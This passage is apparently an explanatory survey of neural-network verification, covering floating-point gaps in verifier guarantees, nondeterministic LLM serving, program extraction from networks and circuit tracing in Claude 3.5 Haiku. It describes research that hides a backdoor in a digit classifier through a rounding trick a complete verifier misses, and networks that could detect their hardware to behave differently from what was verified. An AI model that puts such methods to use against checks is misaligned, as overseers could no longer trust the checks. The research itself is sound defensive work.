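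*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls its result for random networks "an early step", and *Returning to ARC*, by the center's executive director, calls the wider agenda "an ambitious bet". The follow-up work so far mostly concerns random problems too. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers tasks such as counting the solutions of random 3-SAT puzzles. ARC has also launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs. One entrant, in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, trained an estimator on 500,000 random networks and their average activations instead of designing one by hand. The trained estimator uses no sampling when it makes an estimate, but explaining why its estimates are accurate would first require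 interpreting the estimator itself.

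## From the mathematical network to the program that runs

Most proofs about neural networks treat activations as real numbers. But the program that runs has to round nearly every result, and the software underneath may reorder or merge operations to save time.

A verifier can prove that, in exact arithmetic, the output of the max(a, b) network is never less than a. In 32-bit arithmetic, the earlier example of a = 1 and b = −100,000,000 is a counterexample, because rounding makes the output 0 instead of 1. The proof fails only at the line stating that h1 equals a − b. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same weights and inputs give the correct output of 1.

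Rounding errors are usually much smaller. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, the program rounds twice, once for a − b and once for the final sum, and each rounding changes the result by at most 2^−25. The output is therefore within 2^−24 (about 0.00000006) of the true maximum. A proof about real numbers would also hold for the program if it allowed a margin of this size, but few verifiers calculate the margin needed.

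### Guarantees that rounding breaks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for false guarantees from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They trained small image classifiers and darkened a picture until MIPVerify could only just prove that small pixel changes would not alter the predicted class. They then applied the permitted change that came closest to altering the class, and adjusted the pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the running network misclassified the picture.

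The researchers repeated this with five of PyTorch's methods for computing the same convolutional layers. In 82 of 320 attempts, they found a picture that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest method, which also has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The researchers deliberately chose borderline pictures, so this result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's guarantees are false. CROWN, an incomplete verifier and the forerunner of α,β-CROWN, gave no false guarantees for the borderline handwritten digits because its bounds were too loose to guarantee any of them. But Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which CROWN gave a false guarantee, and they found counterexamples with all five methods.

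Someone who controls the weights can do more damage. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a neuron that adds 10^17, −10^17 and 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, numbers near 10^17 lie 16 apart, so the result depends on the order:

(10^17 − 10^17) + 1 = 1

(10^17 + 1) − 10^17 = 0

The running network adds the 1 last, so the neuron can switch on. Because of the rounding error, MIPVerify's solvers treated it as always off. The researchers used this neuron to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds 1 to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every test picture, and the verified region allowed changes of up to 0.1, so every picture has a misclassified version within the region. MIPVerify reported one for only 4.38% of the pictures, the same share as for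 the network without the backdoor.

A simple defence against this attack is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the network's accuracy the same but spoiled the exact cancellation, which disabled the backdoor about half the time. In a test where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the pictures. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

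A more careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that its intervals always contain the exact answer. Attila Szász and others showed in 2025 that this is not enough either, because the running program may add in a different order. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give an example with 2^53, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic:

| Order of addition | Result when the program runs | Verifier's interval |
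|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2^53 + 2. But if the verifier uses the second order and the program uses the first, the program's result lies outside the verifier's interval. A network could use such a sum to detect what hardware it is running on and change its behavior accordingly. The slides also announce a new verifier that allows for changes in the order.

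Proving the verifier correct does not help if the proof assumes real arithmetic. Tobler and others wrote a formally verified program that calculates an upper limit on how fast the top class's lead can shrink as a picture changes. If the lead is 2 and can shrink by at most 5 per unit of distance, it shrinks by at most 1.5 within a distance of 0.3, so every picture within that distance gets the same class. The program uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

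In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false robustness guarantees. For ordinary trained networks, these involved only specially constructed pictures and distances of about 0.000002 or less. Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron's bias in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the next layer to cancel the effect. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers near a million lie 1/16 apart, so an activation of 0.7 becomes 1,000,000.6875 instead of 1,000,000.7, and the sums in the next layer have similar errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 guarantees for test pictures were now false. With a similar change to a classifier of everyday objects, at least 7.9% were false.

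Rounding therefore seems to be a minor threat to these guarantees for an honestly trained network, but it is a serious one for a network from an untrusted source. To address it, Murray keeps the proof about real numbers and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region, much like the margin of 2^−24 for max(a, b). The new check takes milliseconds per picture, and most of the networks Murray tried lose few guarantees under it.

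### Answers that depend on other people's requests

In language models, the order of addition can change from one run to the next. A graphics processor runs small programs called kernels, which often split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and combine the results. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the way a kernel splits the work depends on the size of its input, so the order of addition for the same request can change with what else is in the batch.

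The differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token at a time and bases each on the ones before. Even at "temperature 0", where it always picks the token with the highest score, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and every later token is then based on a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that the same prompt can get different answers mainly because the server's load varies, and the batch size varies with it. A common earlier explanation was that a processor's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes the company's finding that a typical run of a language model usually contains none of the operations that would make this order matter. According to Chugh, the company ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers.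 All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Other measurements show how much this matters for test scores:

- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. The model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.
- *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points in the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a maths competition, using four processors and a 16-bit number format. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the figure was 1.4 points.
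- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of queries to OpenAI's models with fixed random seeds. Differences were rare and concentrated at a small number of token positions.

Servers save work by storing the results for text they have already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reusing these results, like batching, can change the answer, even when the server handles one request at a time, because reuse leaves the model fewer tokens to process at once. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

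Kernels that always add in the same order solve the problem but are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a 34% slowdown for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines' own version. *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that SGLang's benchmarks ran without the stored results, so they leave out part of the normal workload. Xin and colleagues measured larger slowdowns on models spread over several processors, where the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

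Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast kernels already add each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch, but the batch can still influence the code that chooses between kernels and sets their options. Detent treats this code as a graph of values, much as a compiler would, and looks for the smallest set of values to hold constant so that the batch no longer influences the choice. For one attention kernel, the graph has 8,076 values, and holding three of them constant is enough. Users still have to make sure that each kernel is itself unaffected by the batch.

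Repeatable answers also make verification easier. Zombori and colleagues point out that a long parallel sum can be computed in exponentially many orders, and a proof about the running network has to cover every order that might occur. A server that always uses the same order still rounds, but it computes one function, which a proof can describe.

### Testing and checking the translation

A deep-learning compiler turns a network into kernels and may merge several layers into one. The network is the source program, and its weights and layers define exactly what the code should compute, apart from rounding. The lack of a specification, which makes a network's internal steps so hard to check, is therefore much less of a problem here, and the methods for verifying ordinary compilers carry over almost directly.

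NNSmith, which Jiawei Liu and others published in 2023, is a counterpart to Csmith. It generates random valid networks as test cases. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports that in five four-hour runs on PyTorch, NNSmith generated 19,063 test cases and found 296 bugs per run, on average. Most of the bugs were numerical mismatches. GPU-Fuzz, a newer tool that varies the settings of individual operations, found 106 bugs per run, but 26 of these were memory errors, which can be security risks.

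Numerical mismatches are harder to judge than mismatches in Csmith's checksums, because two correct compilers can round differently. The tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a bug. Too strict a threshold gives false alarms, but loosening it too far hides real errors.

Later work tries to generate more useful tests. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) takes the compiler's optimizations into account. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid finding the same known defects repeatedly. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) is among the newest work in this area.

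Translation validation also has a counterpart for neural networks. Training a large model means splitting its calculations across many processors, and mistakes in the splitting can go unnoticed. Suppose one processor computes h1 and another computes h2 − h3. If the code never adds the two results, then for a = 9 and b = 2 the first processor returns 7 instead of 9, and the program keeps running without an error.

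TrainVerify, which Lu, Miao and others presented in 2025, checks for such mistakes by proof. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), TrainVerify takes a description of the model as the specification and proves that the distributed plan is mathematically equivalent to it. To handle the largest models, it works through the plan in stages and shrinks the arrays. The proof does not cover rounding. Splitting a sum between processors changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding, so two programs proved equivalent can still give slightly different numbers.

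Other tools, including Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, apply rewrite rules to two programs and check whether they can reach a common form. The rule that x − y + y equals x, for example, is true for real numbers but fails in 32-bit arithmetic when x = 1 and y = −100,000,000, for the same reason that the max(a, b) network does. Anyone who trusts such a proof has to trust the rules as well as the tool that applies them. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* extends this approach to versions of the same model written in different frameworks, and looks for the rules it needs during the check.

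### Certificates from network verifiers

Marabou can produce a certificate when it finds no counterexample. For example, the earlier proof that the max(a, b) network never returns more than 1 for inputs between 0 and 1 splits on the sign of a − b. In each case, Marabou starts from the constraint that the output is greater than 1 and derives a contradiction. Where the output is a, adding "a > 1" to "1 ≥ a" gives a + 1 > a + 1, which is impossible. The other case leads to the same contradiction for b.

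The certificate is a tree that records the splits, and each branch ends with multipliers for combining the inequalities into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors of its own. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a separate checker written in Imandra, a language designed for proving things about programs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The checker avoids the need to prove Marabou itself correct, which would be nearly infeasible for such complex software.

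The certificates can be very large. Their size depends on how many times Marabou splits the problem, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Users must still trust Imandra and the translation of the network into inequalities. If the inequalities describe real arithmetic, even a perfect checker would accept a certificate that the max(a, b) network never returns less than a, although the 32-bit program can.

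Murray's work has the opposite problem to Tobler's, whose program has a proof but assumes the wrong arithmetic. Murray's theory covers floating-point arithmetic and is proved in Rocq (formerly Coq), but the program that checks the pictures is unverified Python code. Murray used AI tools to write both the proof and the program. Rocq's check of the proof is reliable whoever wrote it, provided that the definitions and assumptions are right, but the Python code has no such check. Closing the whole gap between the mathematical network and the running program would take a proved implementation of a check that allows for rounding, and evidence that the deployed kernels follow the arithmetic it assumes.

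### Proving which network ran

Someone who uses a model over the internet can't see which weights the provider is running, but a cryptographic proof of inference can let them check. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then supplies a proof that a particular output came from running those weights on the user's input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the user can check it without learning the weights.

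Researchers have begun to extend such proofs from inference to training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that turned parts of training into circuits for these proofs, but notes that scaling up remains an open challenge. Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang argued in 2026 that zero-knowledge verification is possible even for the training of frontier models.

Rounding also complicates methods that need less computation. The simplest is to run the same request again and compare the results, but different hardware can produce different numbers even when the provider is honest. *TAO* (2025) therefore accepts any result within a tolerance for each operation, set using both theoretical limits and measured errors. If two parties disagree, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. This avoids the overhead of making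 every processor agree exactly, but it leaves some room for deliberate changes within the tolerances.

None of these proofs shows what algorithm the weights implement. A proof of inference for the max(a, b) network would confirm that the server used the weights 1, −1, 0 and so on, but it wouldn't show whether h1 represents the excess of a over b or a flag. If someone brightened the top left pixel and the digit classifier with the hidden backdoor classified a 3 as a 4, a proof of inference would correctly confirm that the network had run as specified.

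## Networks trained or rewritten to be easier to check

The methods described so far try to check a trained network as it is. Developers can also extract an ordinary program from the network, verify that program and run it instead, or they can constrain training so that the network's steps are simple from the start.

### From a recurrent network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction of programs from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory. At each item, it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the item, then computes an output from the new state. The method, MIPS, has four steps:

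1. Train networks of different sizes on a task and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. Simplify the weights. Many sets of weights give the same outputs, so MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state to get simpler ones, then rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Find discrete states. MIPS groups the hidden states from many runs into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
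4. Fit a formula. The labels turn each part of the network into a lookup table, and MIPS looks for the simplest formula that reproduces the table.

The third step in effect finds an abstraction map automatically. Suppose a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS would map the hidden state to the integer k.

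In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. The resulting program starts from the rightmost digits. If s and t are the current digits of the two numbers, it computes:

digit of the sum = remainder when carry + s + t is divided by 2

next carry = 1 if carry + s + t is more than 1, otherwise 0

This is ordinary column addition in binary.

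Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, and MIPS solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that had to work out the program from examples, solved 30, but it did not solve 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS failed on the task of tracking the largest number seen so far, although a short formula, b + ReLU(a − b), updates the current maximum b when a new number a arrives. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fit. Others failed because the network stored information in continuous quantities rather than discrete states.

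The researchers then translated the addition program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. After adding the intermediate conditions that the verifier needed, they proved that the program always gives the same result as Dafny's own addition for 10-bit numbers. A computer could have tested all of the roughly one million pairs of 10-bit numbers. But the example shows that a program can be proved correct when its specification comes from outside the network. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still be wrong on some untested pair, but this doesn't matter if the program replaces it.

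### Decompiling transformers

Researchers had already recovered RASP programs from transformers that Tracr had compiled. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered such programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. They first translated the whole network into a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed scaling can replace layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector according to its own spread.

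The exact translation is usually far too long to read, because every path through the network gets its own variables. A one-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a text became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model for the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed parts that had little effect on the answers and replaced learned matrices with simple operations where they could. This shortened both programs to three lines, which compute each character's proportion of the text and use it as that character's score. In "abbcb", for example, b has the highest score, 3/5.

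Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random test inputs. That standard would be too low for a C compiler. The method can find a good interpretation of the network, but it doesn't guarantee semantic preservation.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) is closer to translation validation. It uses a solver to search a stated finite set for an input on which a circuit and a program give different answers. If there is none, the two are equivalent on that set, though only in exact arithmetic. When a circuit is too complicated for the solver, the method checks the program against a simpler substitute for the circuit, and the proof covers only the substitute. *BlockCert* (2025) instead uses an idea from proof-carrying code. It replaces blocks of a transformer with explicit approximations and attaches a certificate to each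 one. A small verifier can recheck the certificate, but the certificate records only how closely the approximation matches the block on a chosen dataset, not on every input.

### Letting networks learn and programs run

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose replacing powerful neural networks in general with verified code. They argue that networks are better than other methods at learning, but not at running what they have learned. During training, gradients show how to adjust the weights to reduce the error, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training has found a good algorithm, they expect that ordinary code should be able to run it just as efficiently, with no loss of performance.

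One paper proposes that people write the specification with help from AI. AI systems would then write the code, either directly or by extracting it from a trained network, along with a proof that it meets the specification. People would have to trust the proof checker but not the AI systems. Checkers can be very small, and one mentioned in the paper has 300 lines of Python.

This division of labour works well for finding proofs. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose lemmas and invariants (conditions that stay true throughout a loop), and an established verifier checks each proposal. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof. However, the system also uses a neural network to translate the user's program into the verifier's language, and a proof about the translation applies to the original only if the translation is faithful.

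Deciding what to prove about the extracted code is harder. Code proved equivalent to the network would also reproduce the network's mistakes. Addition can be specified independently of the network, but nobody has a complete specification of a good translation or a helpful answer. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They acknowledge that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to formalize. A program that satisfies a safety property could still perform its task badly.

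Their argument about performance also assumes that what the network has learned can be written as a manageable program. Any network is already a program, made up of a few lines of arithmetic and a very long list of weights, so rewriting it in Python makes it easier to check only if the list gets much shorter. Where models trained on short inputs also worked on longer ones, Huang and colleagues could decompile them for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. They failed in all six cases where the models did not work on longer inputs. They suspect that these models rely on heuristics that can't be written as a short program. They also think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, although one might describe some of its individual skills.

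Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that computers have a finite number of states, so any safety property that always holds must have a proof. But even the shortest proof may be almost as long as a check of every case.

### Transformers built from readable operations

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a restricted transformer that converts directly into Python, instead of decompiling an ordinary one. Its residual stream consists of named variables that never overlap, as in a Tracr network. Each attention head compares one variable at the current position with one variable at other positions, using a fixed rule for which values match. Some heads then copy a value from the nearest match, and others count the matches. Each MLP is a lookup table. The last step adds up weighted scores for the possible answers, so it still uses arbitrary real numbers.

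Gradients can't adjust a choice between discrete options, so each component starts with a mixture of options, which training gradually narrows to one. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another restricted design, the Discrete Transformer.

Friedman and colleagues tested their design on seven small tasks with inputs of at most 16 symbols, and got above 99% accuracy on five. The learned program for sorting up to eight symbols had about 300 lines, not counting the weights for the final scores. Much of it consisted of heuristics, such as an attention head that looks for a 1 when filling the first places in the sorted list and for a 4 when filling later ones. A hand-written RASP program can sort with two layers and one attention head, but the best learned program used three layers with eight heads in each.

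Readable code doesn't have to be correct, as Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found when they trained and checked such programs again. One program labels each symbol with the number of times it appears in the input. It got every sampled test right, but a solver found that it labels seven copies of the symbol 4 with sixes. The code counts to seven correctly. However, its list of possible answers stops at six, because no training example had needed a seven. (If seven symbols come at random from a set of six, they are all the same only once in 46,656 draws.)

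The researchers then ran a similar model on all 335,922 possible inputs, and it was wrong on 42 of them, or about one in 8,000. They added examples with larger counts to the training data and trained five new models, all of which got every input right.

A second program shows how hard it can be to understand readable code. It lists the symbols in an input from most to least frequent. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. These are the scores for the second place:

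| Contribution | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The program correctly counts four 4s, but the learned weights then use this count to lower the score for 3 much more than the score for 4. Someone could check the counting step and find nothing wrong. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole ranking method.

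Converting a network's mixtures of options into discrete choices can reduce its accuracy. Partway through training, a network for adding numbers got 90.5% of answers completely right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right. Longer training narrowed the gap, but the network still ended at 56.1%. These results are evidence against the expectation that code can replace a network without losing accuracy, at least with this method of conversion.

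The researchers later changed the training data, added attention heads and altered the length of training, which together raised accuracy on addition to 76.3%. But the checks still found errors in the best programs for six of the study's nine tasks. The checks also took much longer as inputs grew. On one task, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and did not finish within eight hours for length eight, so the researchers instead ran the program on every input of length eight.

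### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a looser restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. They also limited the activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

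The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks, each requiring a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it well with every other activation fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar overall loss. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

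One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (such as neurons) and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes two values at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

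Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and uses a high average as the sign of a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the removal tests alone, because the researchers used their interpretation to predict a new error in the complete model.

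Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in detail. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They think full confidence in the circuits requires some form of causal scrubbing. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

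Sparse weights could also make proofs easier. In the earlier example of 10,000 small errors, the worst case was 100 times the typical total. If only one error in 1,000 remained, leaving 10, the worst case would be about three times the typical total. But the remaining weights may be larger, and errors can still build up from layer to layer.

The main disadvantage of sparse models is the computation they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

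### Layers without ReLU

Designers can also remove ReLU and similar functions from the MLP layers. A bilinear layer computes pairs of weighted sums and multiplies the two sums in each pair. Each output is then a sum of terms such as ab and a², where a and b are inputs, so the weights directly give the effect of every pair of inputs. A verifier doesn't have to check separate "on" and "off" cases, as it would with ReLU. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a single multiplication computes the logical AND of x and y exactly.

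The maximum of two numbers shows what such a layer gives up. The graph of max(a, b) has a sharp bend where a equals b, and sums of products are always smooth, so no number of bilinear layers can compute it exactly. For a and b between 0 and 1, one layer can compute this approximation:

max(a, b) ≈ (a + b)/2 + (a − b)²/2 + 1/16

The formula (a + b)/2 + (a − b)²/2 + 1/16 approximates the larger of a and b to within 1/16 when they differ by at most 1, but for a = 9 and b = 2 it gives about 30 instead of 9. Adding layers allows better approximations but makes the formula harder to inspect. The highest power can double with each layer, so ten layers can produce terms of degree 1,024.

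### How the cost changes with size

Programmers also write software differently when they intend to verify it. CompCert, for example, uses small passes and a separate checker for register allocation, and Dafny's users add conditions and invariants to their code. This can take a "gargantuan" effort, as Tegmark and Omohundro describe the work behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof. But most of that work happens before the program runs. Code compiled by CompCert was only about 12% slower than code compiled by GCC, whereas a weight-sparse model needs at least 100 times the computation every time it runs.

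A programmer can also reorganize a known algorithm without changing what it computes. But training has to find an algorithm within the restrictions, and it may fail even when one exists. For many of their tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write by hand a perfect program that training did not find, so they regard training as the main obstacle.

Standard transformers did better than the restricted design on most of the small algorithmic tasks. The gap widened with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The restricted design did better at recognizing names in news articles, scoring 76.1 out of 100 compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

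Better training would not always keep lookup tables small. Lee and colleagues wrote a program by hand that ranks symbols by frequency, and its lookup table grows roughly as N^V, where N is the input length and V is the number of different symbols. For N = 8 and V = 6, the table has about 262,000 entries. Doubling both numbers raises this to about 280 trillion. They do not claim that their program is the smallest, so a more compact one may exist.

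When Gao and colleagues made weight-sparse models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models predicted code better and their circuits got smaller. Allowing more nonzero weights also improved the predictions but made the circuits larger. The researchers have not yet managed to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

These curves compare prediction quality with circuit size and do not account for computation. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more zeros, and standard matrix routines still spend time multiplying by them. Gao and colleagues hope to reduce this waste, but they do not expect models with this kind of sparsity to ever be as efficient as dense ones. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 for study, or training sparse models to mirror how a dense model handles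 a narrow but important set of tasks.

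## How far the methods reach in large language models

Developers rarely train language models with verification in mind, and the readable sparse models are much smaller than the models people use. To look inside an ordinary model, researchers can leave it unchanged and train a second, more readable model to imitate parts of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two long studies of this approach in March 2025.

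### Dictionaries of features

Superposition makes single neurons poor candidates for variables. A sparse dictionary is a way to find better ones. It is a list of directions, called features, with many more features than an activation vector has numbers. It describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features. Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the dictionary has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third, so the sparsest description uses only the third.

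Researchers train the dictionary on recorded activations, with a penalty for inaccurate reconstruction and another for having many strongly active features. They then look at the texts where each feature is most active and give the feature a name.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations that it reads, which gives possible variables but not the steps between them. A transcoder imitates a step: it reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

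features at layer k = JumpReLU(Eₖ × residual stream at layer k)

predicted MLP output at layer m = sum over k ≤ m of Dₖₘ × features at layer k

Training sets the matrices E and D. JumpReLU replaces any number below a threshold with 0 and leaves the others alone.

The largest transcoder for a small research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

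### Replacing the layers

Researchers can use a transcoder to build a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but replaces every MLP layer with the transcoder's features. Errors can build up because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest tokens, which the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, and every token the original predicted incorrectly.

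Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They add the difference between the real and predicted output of each MLP back as a constant, called the error term. They also hold the attention patterns (the proportions in which attention layers mix information from different positions) and the normalization scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

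The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Suppose someone explains the max(a, b) network as "return a". For a = 3 and b = 5, the network returns 5, so the error term is 2 and the corrected explanation also returns 5. The mistake shows up only when a value changes. If a rises to 4 and the error term stays at 2, the corrected explanation returns 6, while the network still returns 5.

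### Tracing a single answer

If researchers hold the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading to the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

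*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph has a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to favor "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

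Addition is a useful case because researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the approximate size of the answer, and another gives its final digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they make 95 more likely. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong final digit. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, a result they could explain less clearly.

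They also give a short proof that the intermediate features are needed. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its input for 1 + 4 plus its input for 2 + 3 must equal its input for 1 + 3 plus its input for 2 + 4. If the feature is on for both of the first two sums, it must also be on for at least one of the other two, neither of which is 5, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, whatever its weights. The proof covers what one feature in the replacement can do and doesn't establish whether the model adds correctly.

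Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in these cases the researchers describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the examples "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. For instance, they found features for a planned rhyme active before the model began the line, but only in about half of the poems they examined.

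### Where the tracing fails

Holding the attention patterns fixed removes part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that the model attended to the earlier one because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

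When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, it refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, which is a problem when the model invents an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

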